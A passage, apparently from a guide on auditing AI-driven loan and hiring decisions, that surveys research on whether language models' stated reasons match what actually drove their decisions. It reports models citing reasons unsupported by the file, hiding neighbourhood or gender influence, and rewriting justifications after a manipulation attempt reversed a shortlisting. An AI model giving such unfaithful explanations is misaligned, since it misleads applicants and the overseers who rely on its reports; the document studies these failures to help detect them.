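On questions that mostly required recall, the probe and forced answering often predicted the model's final answer correctly from the start, well before the text indicated an answer. For example, when asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to "recall the term", then went through all four options three times. The probe had predicted R1's final answer with over 90 per cent confidence before R1 wrote any of this. On graduate-level science questions, R1's text and activations revealed the answer at about the same pace. GPT-OSS showed a smaller difference between the two kinds of question.

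On the recall questions, stopping R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95 per cent shortened its reasoning text by 68 per cent and kept 97 per cent of its accuracy. So most of that text wasn't needed to get the answer.

An early prediction can still be wrong. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe had reached 90 per cent confidence in one option before R1's reasoning mentioned that the question specified Python 3 and R1 switched to another. Boppana and colleagues treat such turning points as signs of real uncertainty. They write that turning points occur almost exclusively in responses where the probe's confidence shifts a lot, but for R1 they counted 4.5 per 100 steps in less confident responses and 2.0 in consistently confident ones. A phrase such as "Wait, let me reconsider" is therefore only modest evidence that the model was undecided.

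### Which tests a customer can run

| Test | What it requires | Possible on a hosted model that hides its reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without reasoning | A way to turn reasoning off | If the supplier offers one |
| Cut, reword or delete steps, then ask again | Readable text | Only for steps in the visible reply |
| Insert an error and continue, or resample | The raw reasoning, and a way to make the model continue from it | No |
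| Probe | The model's activations | No |

A customer of a hosted model can ask it to write out its reasoning steps in the reply and then test those steps. But the model may have already reached its answer in hidden reasoning, so the result would apply only to the visible steps. Editing a supplier's summary of the hidden reasoning is even less useful, because the model did not use the summary to reach its answer.

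The lender in the example has an open-weight model, so it can run all four tests. To train a probe, it would need many past cases with the model's decisions. Resampling 20 sentences with 400 continuations each takes 8,000 runs per refusal, so it suits a disputed case or a small sample better than routine checks.

### Why results from mathematics may not carry over

Most of this evidence comes from problems with one correct answer. Different lines of reasoning tend to reach that answer, so many steps are replaceable. Two sensible assessments of a borderline loan can end in different decisions, so a single phrase in the reasoning could matter more. When Basu and Chakraborty gave Claude Opus invented reviews with a single clear cue, deleting a reasoning step changed its answer 3 per cent of the time. When the cues conflicted, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, the figure was 35 per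 cent. A lender that tests only clear-cut applications could therefore underestimate how often the reasoning steps affect decisions on borderline ones.

Results vary even between multiple-choice exams with the same format. Jia and Mu found that Gemma followed inserted errors in 7.5 per cent of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7 per cent in global facts. It is also harder to insert an error into a judgement than into a figure. An engineer can change 37.5 to 27.5 and know that the new figure is wrong, but changing a judgement to "eight months is a reasonable time in a job" only replaces one opinion with another.

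Du and colleagues ran one test on moral judgements, using 100 online posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. In 58 per cent of the model's responses, at least one step clearly changed the likely verdict. When the prompt added that an expert thought the person was not in the wrong, the figure fell to 15 per cent. A postcode could similarly make a refusal nearly certain before the model starts writing, so that every step has an advantage close to zero. An applicant's hopeless debts would produce the same result for a legitimate reason.

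In other cases, a factor affects the decision through the reasoning, but no single sentence reveals its influence. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates, changing only the name on each résumé to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. They grouped similar sentences from thousands of passages of reasoning and measured how each group affected the decision. Calling a candidate overqualified, for instance, made an interview less likely. When they compared names suggesting a Black woman and a White man, differences in which kinds of sentence appeared accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the name's effect on the decision. This is a rough estimate from one small model and eight résumés, and the link was statistically significant for only five of the résumés. If the estimate is right, an engineer could show that "overqualified" led to a rejection but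 would still have to change the name to discover that it had made the word more likely.

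## Testing the reasons given for a decision

An engineer can test a stated reason by changing a detail such as a name or a postcode and rerunning the case. The test works on any stated reason, whether it comes from the log, a refusal letter or the model's own list of what mattered most. It requires only the model's inputs and outputs, so it can be used even on a hosted model whose reasoning is hidden.

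### Changing one factor, then keeping only one

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, describe a version of this test that they developed at the US bank BNY:

1. Give the model a fixed list of factor names. Ask it for a decision and the three factors that most influenced it.
2. Change one factor, leave the rest of the case alone and ask for the decision again. Do this for each factor in turn.
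3. Keep one factor, mask or remove the others and ask again. Do this for each factor too.
4. Compare the results with the three factors the model cited.

Each factor gets two scores between 0 and 1:

- Necessity = runs in which the decision changed / valid runs with that factor changed
- Sufficiency = runs in which the decision stayed the same / valid runs with only that factor kept

Having models choose their reasons from a fixed list of factors stops a change of wording from looking like a change of reason. When models could name factors in their own words, the wording at a given position in their top three changed 93 per cent of the time between repeats of the same question. With a fixed list, this fell to 24 per cent. But a model can't cite a factor that isn't on the list, so a lender should include factors it hopes don't affect the decision, such as postcode.

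The size of the change also affects the score. Pawar and colleagues usually replaced a value with the most different valid one. In one of their tasks, changing the factor that models cited first gave an average necessity of 0.706 when the change was large and 0.311 when it was small. A lender would therefore learn very little from changing an applicant's time in a job from eight months to nine.

### How well the cited factors match the scores

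Pawar and colleagues tried this on two tasks with 100 invented cases each. In one, the model matched a client, described by 18 facts, to one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk of a user's prompt containing three or four risky passages from 1 to 5. They tested eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, counting GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort as four models. They ran each change three times.

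| Average over the eight models | Advisor choice | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Rank correlation with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An uncited factor beat a cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited factor beat a cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the model listed its three factors in the same order as their scores, and −1 means the reverse order. Swapping two adjacent factors gives 0.5. When models listed their reasons for an advisor, the average correlation was somewhat below 0.5.

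The 58 per cent figure makes the models' explanations look worse than they are. With 18 facts and no ties, all but 1 of the 816 possible choices of three would leave out a stronger factor, so the models' citations clearly carried some information about what influenced them. The test is also harsh, because it compares the highest-scoring of 15 uncited factors with the lowest-scoring of three cited ones, and with only three runs per change, some factors will score highly by luck. Even so, the highest-scoring uncited factor had an average necessity of 0.698, close to the 0.731 of the factor that models cited first. A bank that copied the three cited factors into a letter would often omit something important.

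GPT-5.4 was better at choosing which factors to cite when it reasoned more. In the advisor task, the share of responses that left out a factor with higher sufficiency fell from 76 per cent with reasoning disabled to 60, 48 and 40 per cent at low, medium and high effort. The correlation between the order of the cited factors and their necessity improved less steadily, rising from 0.194 to 0.452 at medium effort and then falling to 0.353 at high effort. A lender should therefore run the test at the effort setting it uses for real decisions.

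In the risk task, models cited attempts to talk a chatbot out of its rules more often than any other factor, although openly harmful requests affected the ratings more. Models may tend to give reasons that sound serious. A loan model could likewise cite "short time in job", a standard reason for refusing credit, more often than its effect on decisions warrants.

### Testing the refused loan

To test the logged reason in the loan example, an engineer changes each fact to a value typical of applicants whom the system only just approves, and reruns the case 20 times per change. The engineer also reruns the original case, to see how often the decision changes by itself. The results here are invented:

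| Change | Approvals in 20 runs | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – |
| Time in job, from 8 to 14 months | 2 | 0.10 |
| Debt payments, from €900 to €700 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Income, from €2,400 to €2,900 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Postcode, to one across town | 8 | 0.40 |

The logged reason for refusal is the short time in the job. Changing it produced two approvals, compared with one when nothing was changed, so there is no sign here that it mattered. Eight months in the job was also not enough on its own to sustain a refusal, because the model approved 15 of the 20 cases in which only the debts were reduced. The engineer should try a larger change, such as five years, before ruling the reason out.

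The postcode result is more worrying because the written reasoning never mentions the postcode, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 8 approvals and 1 only about once in 50 comparisons. The postcode may be a proxy for ethnicity, but it could also be a proxy for local incomes or house prices, and one swap isn't enough to distinguish these. The engineer should repeat the test with several pairs of postcodes that have similar incomes but different ethnic make-up.

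Twenty runs give only a rough estimate. With 8 approvals in 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 22 to 61 per cent. This result is enough to justify an investigation, but not to rank the postcode reliably against income.

The sufficiency test needs its own control, because a model might refuse simply because the file is empty. Suppose the model refuses 18 times out of 20 when it is given only the postcode. If it also refuses 18 times out of 20 when all four facts are blank, the first result doesn't show that the postcode led to the refusals. The engineer should run the blank file first and then look for factors that raise the refusal rate above that baseline.

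### When several reasons are each enough

As with single reasoning steps, a low necessity score for a factor doesn't always mean that it had no effect. Take another applicant, with three months in the job and debt payments of 1,000 euros on an income of 2,400. The lender's model treats either the short time in the job or the debt ratio of 41.7 per cent as enough for a refusal. This is overdetermination, and it defeats a test that changes one fact at a time:

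| Change | Approvals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Time in job only | 0 |
| Debt payments only | 0 |
| Income only | 0 |
| Postcode only | 0 |
| Time in job and debt payments | 18 |
| Time in job and income | 17 |
| Any other pair | 0 |

All four necessity scores are zero, but the results for pairs show that the decision had two reasons. One is time in the job. The other is debts and income, which count as a single reason because changing either one lowers the debt-to-income ratio.

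*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) proves that when decisions follow fixed rules, a change can reverse a refusal only if it alters at least one fact in every independent reason for the refusal. In one of the paper's cases, a family applying for US public housing has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. Each fact bars the family by itself, so the family is still ineligible if only one changes.

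Benefits refusals may commonly have more than one reason. Arunkumar V turned the eligibility rules for US food assistance and federal student aid into programs and checked every possible combination of facts. Two or more reasons applied in 2,176 of 3,108 refusals for food assistance and in 3,246 of 3,428 for student aid. These are counts of possible cases, and real applicants may be distributed quite differently across them.

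The solution is to change several facts at once and look for the smallest set that reverses the decision. Four facts give 15 combinations, which takes 300 runs if each combination is tested 20 times. The 18 facts in the advisor task give 262,143 combinations, so a tester would have to start with the 153 pairs and stop once some of them reverse the decision.

Changing several inputs together also helps test for proxies, because a model that can't infer ethnicity from a postcode may still infer it from a name. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* describes a 2026 hiring audit in which one rejected candidate scored 28.1. When the auditors neutralised the proxies for protected characteristics together, the score rose to 66.3, enough for the candidate to advance. The audit's explanation assigns about 21.5 points to proxies for sex, age and race, well short of the 38-point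 shift, so the joint result is easier to defend than the split between factors.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern score factors that share responsibility. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of other factors that would have to change before it became decisive. In an 11–0 vote, five people would have to switch sides before any one of the remaining votes decided the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. For the second loan applicant, the time in the job becomes decisive once the debts fall, so *k* is 1 and its responsibility is 1/2. The debts also score 1/2, so neither factor has a score of zero any more.

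Changing several factors at once can still point to a factor that the system never used. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine a bank that rejects all women outright and checks credit scores only for men. Alice, who has bad credit, is refused. Changing only her credit wouldn't reverse the decision, and neither would changing only her gender, because the bank would then check her credit and reject her. Changing both would reverse it, which looks like overdetermination, but the bank never checked her credit score.

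Urbaniak and colleagues resolve this by holding fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check. Changing her gender alone then reverses the decision. A lender can often get this kind of fact from its log. If a fixed rule refused the application before the credit register lookup, the log will contain no lookup, and bad credit can't have been the reason. There is no such record of what happens inside a single call to a language model, so this method helps more with the pipeline than with the model.

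### Mortgage refusals in two neighbourhoods

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, took real mortgage applications that US lenders had refused in 2023 and changed only the neighbourhood. All the applications came from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They paired each one with a copy set in a mostly White area of the same metropolitan region with a similar relative income. Within each of the 8,373 pairs, the applicant's income, loan, debts and loan-to-value ratio were identical, and the prompts differed only in the area's minority share and relative income.

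Four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters then approved or refused each version, choosing their reasons from nine standard codes. Three of the four refused the minority-area version significantly more often in most comparisons by state and group. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B on applications from Hispanic areas in New York.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, would have passed an audit of decisions alone, since it refused both versions at nearly the same rate. But among the New York applications it refused in both versions, it gave the reason "other" for 51.3 per cent when they were placed in Hispanic areas and 7.7 per cent when the same applications were placed in White areas. The neighbourhood has a necessity of zero in these cases, because the application is refused either way, but it changes the reason the applicant is given.

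Some of the reasons the models gave had no support in the application file. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral for 39.7 per cent of the New York applications in Hispanic areas and 25.4 per cent of their matched versions, although the loan-to-value ratio was the same. In 7 of 15 comparisons, a version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history more often for minority areas, even though the prompt contained no credit history.

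None of the nine codes refers to the neighbourhood, so the models could have disclosed its influence only through "other", if at all. The disparity in "other" is therefore ambiguous evidence of concealment. "Other" is also nearly useless as a reason in a letter, and Agarwal and colleagues note that giving it without explanation is close to what Regulation B treats as insufficient.

Instructions to be fair had mixed effects. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A general instruction to comply with equal-credit law widened the gap for Qwen2.5-7B from 4.1 to 6.8 points and led that model to replace specific reasons with "other" for minority areas.

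These gaps may be larger or smaller at a real lender. The prompts left out credit scores and employment history, which could have increased the neighbourhood's influence on the models' decisions. Agarwal and colleagues also used a prompt format that wasn't native to the models, which could have weakened the effect of the fairness instructions in particular. They did not test larger commercial models.

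### Résumé screening

Hiring allows a more direct check, because a tester can delete a qualification from a résumé and see whether the model still credits the candidate with it. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built 210 résumés for 14 jobs, adding or removing known qualifications, and had four open-weight models assess each résumé 20 times.

All four models reliably detected added qualifications. Their detection rates when three required qualifications were removed ranged from 87 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 26 per cent for MiniMax-M3. A screening tool built on MiniMax-M3 could therefore often state that a candidate meets a requirement when the evidence for it is missing.

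The form of the output affects what a necessity test can detect. For a software job, removing three required qualifications lowered MiniMax's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. The model still shortlisted the candidate every time, so those qualifications have a necessity of zero for the yes-or-no decision. An employer that uses a score should test the score as well as the final outcome.

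The order of the résumés mattered too. DeepSeek and a fourth model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, chose the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it came first. A list of factors drawn from the candidate's file would never include presentation order, so employers should rerun comparisons with the order reversed. Writing style can also affect decisions. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, a 2026 audit, reports that rewriting résumés without changing the competence they showed reversed a large fraction of decisions, even for the models that were best at recognising strong candidates.

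Roy and colleagues also looked at whether decisions and reasons stayed consistent when someone tried to manipulate the system, such as by making an unauthorised request to shortlist a candidate. The justification contained a new fault, such as marking a missing qualification as met, in all 93 cases where the attempt reversed the decision, but in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision held. The reasons seem to have followed the decision, which is a good argument for checking them against the résumé whenever someone has overridden the normal process.

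Roy and colleagues found that surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes in India had no significant average effect on scores. Individual scores could still differ sharply. One model gave 55 to "Pooja Nadar" and 78 to "Pooja Duraisamy" for otherwise identical résumés. The researchers picked out such pairs afterwards, and the gaps went in both directions, so these pairs are weak evidence of bias against a group. The name may still have affected the score of the candidate who got 55.

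### Influences that never appear among the reasons

A tester can only change factors that someone has thought of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for factors in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model reads a small sample of applications and proposes factors that might affect the decision. Software then writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without, and compares the decisions. A factor counts as hidden if it significantly shifts the approval rate and the reasoning cites it in at most 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

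Tests on 2,500 synthetic loan applications found hidden factors in all seven models. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the changed decisions. For one application, it called the debt ratio an insurmountable concern in one version and said that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the other. Gemma 3 27B favoured applications written in a formal tone by 4.4 points, an effect few lenders would think to test for.

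These shifts are small, but 3.7 points is a net 370 decisions in every 10,000. The method can miss effects because it measures only the net shift. If a factor turned 50 approvals into refusals and 50 refusals into approvals, the method would show no shift, even though 100 people's results had changed. The software's edits also sometimes alter more than the intended factor, so a lender should read a sample of the pairs before acting on a finding.

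In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measured how well a model's whole explanation matches what influenced its answer. For each concept in a question, they estimated how much changing it affected the model's answers and how often the explanations cited it as an influence. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures.

In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74 per cent of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still preferred the woman in 70 per cent of trials. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

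They then tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical exams:

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The ranking of the models is too uncertain to rely on heavily. The individual cases are more informative. In a medical question about a patient who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival influenced Claude's answer more than any other concept, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always cited her vital signs, which had less than a quarter as much influence.

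Explanations can also score well overall despite a serious omission. In one question, GPT-3.5 had to say which of two volunteers, a rich man and a low-income man, was incompetent. It scored 0.72 because its explanations always cited the strongest influence on its answers, which was what the men were doing. They almost never mentioned wealth, which was nearly as strong an influence. A lender should therefore ask its supplier for the results for each factor, since a model could have a good average score even if its explanations never mentioned the influence of an applicant's postcode.

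### Removing what the explanation leaves out

If a model's explanations leave out a factor, the lender can remove that factor from the model's input. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) automate this in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. The model gives a decision and an explanation, and a second model deletes from the input every factor that the explanation didn't give as a reason. The first model then starts a new conversation and decides again from what is left. The lender keeps only the second decision and its explanation.

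On questions with a planted hint, this raised the correlation between influence and mention from 0.274 to 0.873 for one small model and from 0.335 to 0.924 for another. The gains were smaller on the social bias questions, where the correlation rose from 0.622 to 0.819 for Gemma-4-12B but only from 0.780 to 0.786 for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B improved so little partly because it named different factors each time it answered, so its second explanation could also leave something out.

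For the refused loan, the method would delete the postcode. It would leave the eight months in the file, and the model could still falsely cite them as a reason, because Luo and colleagues don't try to correct stated reasons that had no effect. The method could also delete something the lender wants considered, such as a long record of repayments that the first explanation left out. A lender that knows it doesn't want the postcode to count should keep it out of the prompt, then test whether the applicant's name or employer still reveals the same information.

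### Asking the model what would change its mind

The model can also propose the test itself. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), ten open-weight models classified a text, made a small edit intended to reverse their own answer, and classified the edited version. The edit counted as faithful only if the answer changed.

Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. Asking the model to identify its key reasons before editing made the edits smaller and closer to what human annotators had marked as important, but less likely to reverse the answer. A compliance officer comparing the two sets of edits by eye would probably prefer the set that reversed the answer less often.

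The tasks were simple, such as judging whether a film review was positive, so the success rates are weak evidence about loan decisions. The procedure is still easy to reuse. If the loan model gives "two years in the job" as the change that would have led to approval, the engineer can make that change and run the application 20 times. The claim is false if the model keeps rejecting the application, while approval supports the claim but leaves open whether a different postcode would have worked as well.

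### Whether this is enough for a duty of accuracy

These tests all show how decisions respond to changes in the case. Pawar and colleagues state that their scores do not recover a model's internal computation, and two models could respond identically for different internal reasons. A lender's lawyer might reasonably worry that a duty to describe the procedure "actually applied" requires more than these tests provide.

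For the most part, the law probably doesn't require an account of a model's internal reasoning. The Court of Justice suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. That explanation concerns only inputs and outputs, as do the reasons that Regulation B requires.

Looking inside the model wouldn't remove the need for reruns either. An engineer might find that the model's activations encode the applicant's likely ethnicity, but the model might never use that information in its decisions. To find out, the engineer would have to change that information in the activations and rerun the model to see whether the refusal changed.

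The stronger objection is that a lender might test too little. Reruns are good evidence that the debts mattered but much weaker evidence that nothing else did, and Regulation B forbids leaving out a principal reason. To rely on reruns, the lender should test every fact in the prompt, alone and in combination, on the model version and settings that made the decision, and use the log to rule out factors that the pipeline never reached. Even then, it would have grounds to say only that "with debt payments of 700 euros, the system would usually have approved this loan", not that the model "was concerned about" the debts.

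Given the invented results, a letter that gave the short time in the job as the reason would fail this standard. A letter that named only the debts would be true but possibly incomplete, since changing the postcode led to approval in 8 of 20 runs. The lender should remove the postcode from the prompt and decide the application again, because leaving it out of the letter would not fix the problem.

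## Writing the explanation that the affected person receives

Suppose the lender takes the postcode out of the prompt, decides the application again, and the model still refuses it. An engineer repeats the tests on the new decision, with these invented results:

| Change | Approvals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Time in job, from 8 to 14 months | 1 |
| Debt payments, from €900 to €700 | 18 |
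| Income, from €2,400 to €2,900 in the same job | 17 |
| Income of €2,900 in a new job, which resets the time in job to zero | 3 |

The lender now has to turn this table into a letter that the applicant can understand, dispute and use.

### Two letters about the same refusal

The quickest letter to write copies its reason from the logged reasoning:

> We have refused your loan application. You have been in your current job for eight months, which is a short time. You are welcome to apply again when you have been in the job longer.

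A letter built from the tests might read:

> We have refused your loan application because your debt payments of 900 euros a month are too high for your income of 2,400 euros a month. An automated system made this decision. When we tested your application on it with different figures, it usually approved the loan if your debt payments were 700 euros a month, or if your income in your present job was 2,900 euros a month. Being in your job for fourteen months instead of eight made no difference. We took your income from your payslips and your debt payments from the credit register. If either figure is wrong, please tell us and we will decide again. You can also ask a member of staff to review the decision, and tell us anything that person should consider. This letter replaces our earlier one, which gave the wrong reason. We have decided your application again without your postcode, which may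 have affected the first decision.

| Part of the letter | Copied from the log | Built from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Time in job, which had no measurable effect | Debts relative to income; changing either figure usually reversed the refusal |
| Figures | Only the eight months | Both figures that mattered, with their sources |
| Advice | Wait and reapply, which would probably lead to another refusal | Two changes that worked when the engineer tried them |
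| Objecting | Nothing | Correct a figure, or ask for a review |
| First decision | Repeats its mistake | Admits the mistake and the possible role of the postcode |

The applicant couldn't tell from the wording which letter was true. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) quotes a passage on what refused borrowers should learn. The passage's examples include a recent change of employment and an "already over-extended financial situation".

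Regulation B would not require the figures or the advice, but they serve one of its purposes. Shanklin and colleagues point out that US notices are also meant to help people correct errors, and an applicant can spot a wrong income only if the letter states it. A lender might prefer to leave out the last paragraph, but an applicant in the EU could still ask about the first decision, and the lender would then have to explain what the system actually applied to it.

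### Advice that this applicant can follow

Recourse is a change the affected person can make that would alter the decision. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, argue that lenders can't determine recourse from the model alone, because a change that is easy for one person may be impossible for another. They distinguish hard constraints, which are facts a person can't change, from soft ones, which make some changes harder than others. They suggest asking people about both before calculating any advice. A person could mark the facts they can't change and score the rest for difficulty.

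The scores then weight the effort of each change:

Effort = sum over the changed facts of (difficulty × size of the change)

In the loan example, raising the income from 2,400 to 2,900 euros is a 20.8 per cent change, and cutting the debt payments from 900 to 700 euros is a 22.2 per cent change. Without weights, the income looks slightly easier to change. If the applicant scores the difficulty of changing income as 5 and debts as 2, multiplying each percentage by its score gives efforts of 104 and 44, so the letter should list the debts first.

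Changing one fact can also change another. The quickest way to earn 2,900 euros may be to change employers, but the model gave approval in only 3 of 20 runs when the higher income came with a new job. The letter therefore specifies income "in your present job". Budde and colleagues account for such side effects with a causal model of how the facts depend on each other.

In their experiments, when they ruled out changes that a person couldn't make, the method more often failed to find advice that would work or that led to a realistic set of facts. Taking these limits into account also revealed differences between social groups in how hard the advice was to follow, which a lender would miss if it assumed that everyone could raise their income.

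### A true reason can lead to a second refusal

The second loan applicant in the previous section had been in the job for only three months and had high debt payments, and either one was enough for a refusal. A letter that mentioned only the short time in the job would be accurate, but the applicant could wait a year, reapply and be refused again because of the debts.

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V measures how often explanations fail in this way. An explanation is "recourse-valid" if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while everything else, including what the person is asking for, stays the same. Let *C* be the cited facts, apart from what the person is asking for, and let *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on be the independent reasons, each of them a smallest set of facts that is enough for refusal. The rule from the previous section, that a change must touch every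 independent reason, then has an exact form:

An explanation is recourse-valid if and only if *C* shares at least one fact with every *R*

If *C* misses one of the reasons completely, that reason stays in place whatever the person does about the cited facts, and it is enough for a refusal. For the second applicant, *R*₁ is the time in the job and *R*₂ is the debts together with the income:

| Facts the letter cites | Shares a fact with *R*₁ | Shares a fact with *R*₂ | Can acting on it work? |
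|---|---|---|---|
| Time in job | Yes | No | No |
| Debts and income | No | Yes | No |
| Time in job and debts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A single reason is therefore enough for recourse only if it shares a fact with each of the others. Arunkumar V checked this on seven sets of fixed rules, three for US benefits and four for access to computer systems. In six of them, naming one correct reason almost never gave recourse when there were several reasons. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact, and any one of them was enough.

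Arunkumar V then drew 60 refusals from each set of rules, half with one reason and half with several, and had language models explain them from the rules and the application. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations under various instructions. Because a program made the decisions, it could also calculate exactly which explanations were recourse-valid:

| Independent reasons | 11 small open-weight models | Same models, told to name every rule | 5 leading commercial models |
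|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 84% |

Checking whether an explanation's reasons were true did not show whether acting on it would overturn the refusal. Across all 20 models, 37 per cent of the explanations that gave at least one complete, correct reason would still have left a person who acted on them refused. Language models acting as judges rated 84 to 89 per cent of explanations as correct, but those ratings were a poor guide to which explanations would work. When asked directly whether acting on an explanation would work, one strong judge, GPT-6 Luna, distinguished almost perfectly between those that would and those that would not, while a weaker judge did much worse.

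Instructing three small models to tell the applicant exactly what would need to change hardly helped. When a program applied the changes they proposed, only 17 to 21 per cent of the explanations led to approval. When the models were given a calculated list of every reason, an average of 95 per cent did. A lender should therefore calculate the reasons first and use the model, if at all, only to word them.

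An explanation that cites every fact in the file passes this measure whenever any recourse exists, so a lender also has to check that each cited fact mattered. The test cases also came from fixed rules, for which a program can list every reason. If a language model makes the decision, the lender's own tests may miss some reasons.

For the second applicant, the letter should name both problems and say that fixing only one would not have been enough. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) offers useful wording for this, and found that people prefer it to a version without the reason at the end. Adapted to this case, it would read: "Even if you had lowered your debt payments to 700 euros, we would still have refused your application, because you have been in your job for three months."

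Sometimes no change an applicant could make would alter the result. Facts such as age or citizenship, combined with what the person had asked for, were enough for refusal in 45 to 86 per cent of the possible benefit refusals with several reasons, depending on the programme. In these cases, an honest letter would state that the applicant can't change the result by changing their circumstances, and focus on how to correct an error or ask for a review.

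### Whether different groups get different explanations

A model could write very different letters to two applicants who were refused for the same reason. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested five models on 80 scenarios from hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each prompt stated the decision and asked the model only to explain it. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a demographic detail, usually signalled by a name, so the five models produced 400 pairs of explanations.

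Veldanda compared the explanations in each pair on eight measures:

| What the measure covers | How Veldanda measured it | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words | 0.46 |
| Detail | Number of distinct points | 0.77 |
| Tone | Score from negative to positive | 0.68 |
| Certainty | Weighted frequency of phrases such as "might" | 0.81 |
| Reading difficulty | US school grade level | 0.86 |
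| Variety of words | Share of words that are different | 0.59 |
| Specialist terms | Share of words from a list for that field | 0.77 |
| Link to the decision | How much the text differs from one justifying the opposite decision | 0.57 |

These figures are weak evidence of unequal treatment, even though an effect size of 0.8 is large by the usual convention. Veldanda calculated each one by dividing the average gap between paired explanations, ignoring its direction, by the standard deviation of those gaps. Any two explanations will differ a little, so the average will be above zero even if the differences are due to chance. If chance differences followed a bell curve centred on zero, the average gap would be 0.80 of the curve's standard deviation and the gaps' standard deviation would be 0.60 of it. The effect size would then be 1.32, which is higher than any in the table. The study would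 have needed pairs of names from the same group to show how large the gaps are without a demographic difference.

The results that keep the direction of the gap are more informative:

- Explanations for women were 17.3 words longer on average than those for men, and made 1.25 more distinct points.
- Explanations for Muslims made 1.55 fewer distinct points than those for Christians. They were also 14.2 words shorter, but this difference was not statistically significant.
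- Explanations for racial minorities and White people, and for older and younger people, did not differ significantly in length, detail, tone, reading difficulty or specialist terms.

The finding about religion comes from only eight scenarios. Four of the 25 comparisons of this kind were significant at the 5 per cent level, when chance alone would produce about one. These four results are worth following up but aren't conclusive.

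Large gaps between individual letters are a problem even if no group loses out on average. With Qwen3 32B, the two explanations in a pair differed in length by an average of 74 words, compared with 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. Veldanda told the two models with the largest disparities to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the gaps in length, tone, certainty or reading difficulty.

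A lender can avoid most of this by inserting only the tested reasons and figures into a fixed template. Applicants with the same reasons then get the same sentences, whatever their names are.

### What explanations do to the people who review decisions

An applicant who asks for a review depends on a loan officer to notice when the model is wrong. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether showing the officer the model's reasoning helps.

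Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave students visual puzzles along with an AI's answers, four in ten of which were wrong. When the AI was wrong, students who also saw a fluent written explanation rejected its answer and found the right one in 16.2 per cent of cases. Those who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer did so in 37.5 per cent. Each group had only 20 students, and the overall test across four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI systems, so the two groups did not see the same mistakes.

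In a second experiment, with questions from the US law school admission test, students corrected 47.5 per cent of the AI's errors when given a written explanation, 35.0 per cent when given probabilities and 27.5 per cent when given only the answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem because readers can compare the argument directly with the text. They could not isolate the cause, since the AI systems also differed between the experiments.

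Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Cohen and colleagues had 27 students answer puzzles in three stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent, and it was 48.8 per cent after they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no difference in confidence between people who saw explanations and people who didn't.

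The format of the reasoning matters too. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning in six formats, some of it with one planted error:

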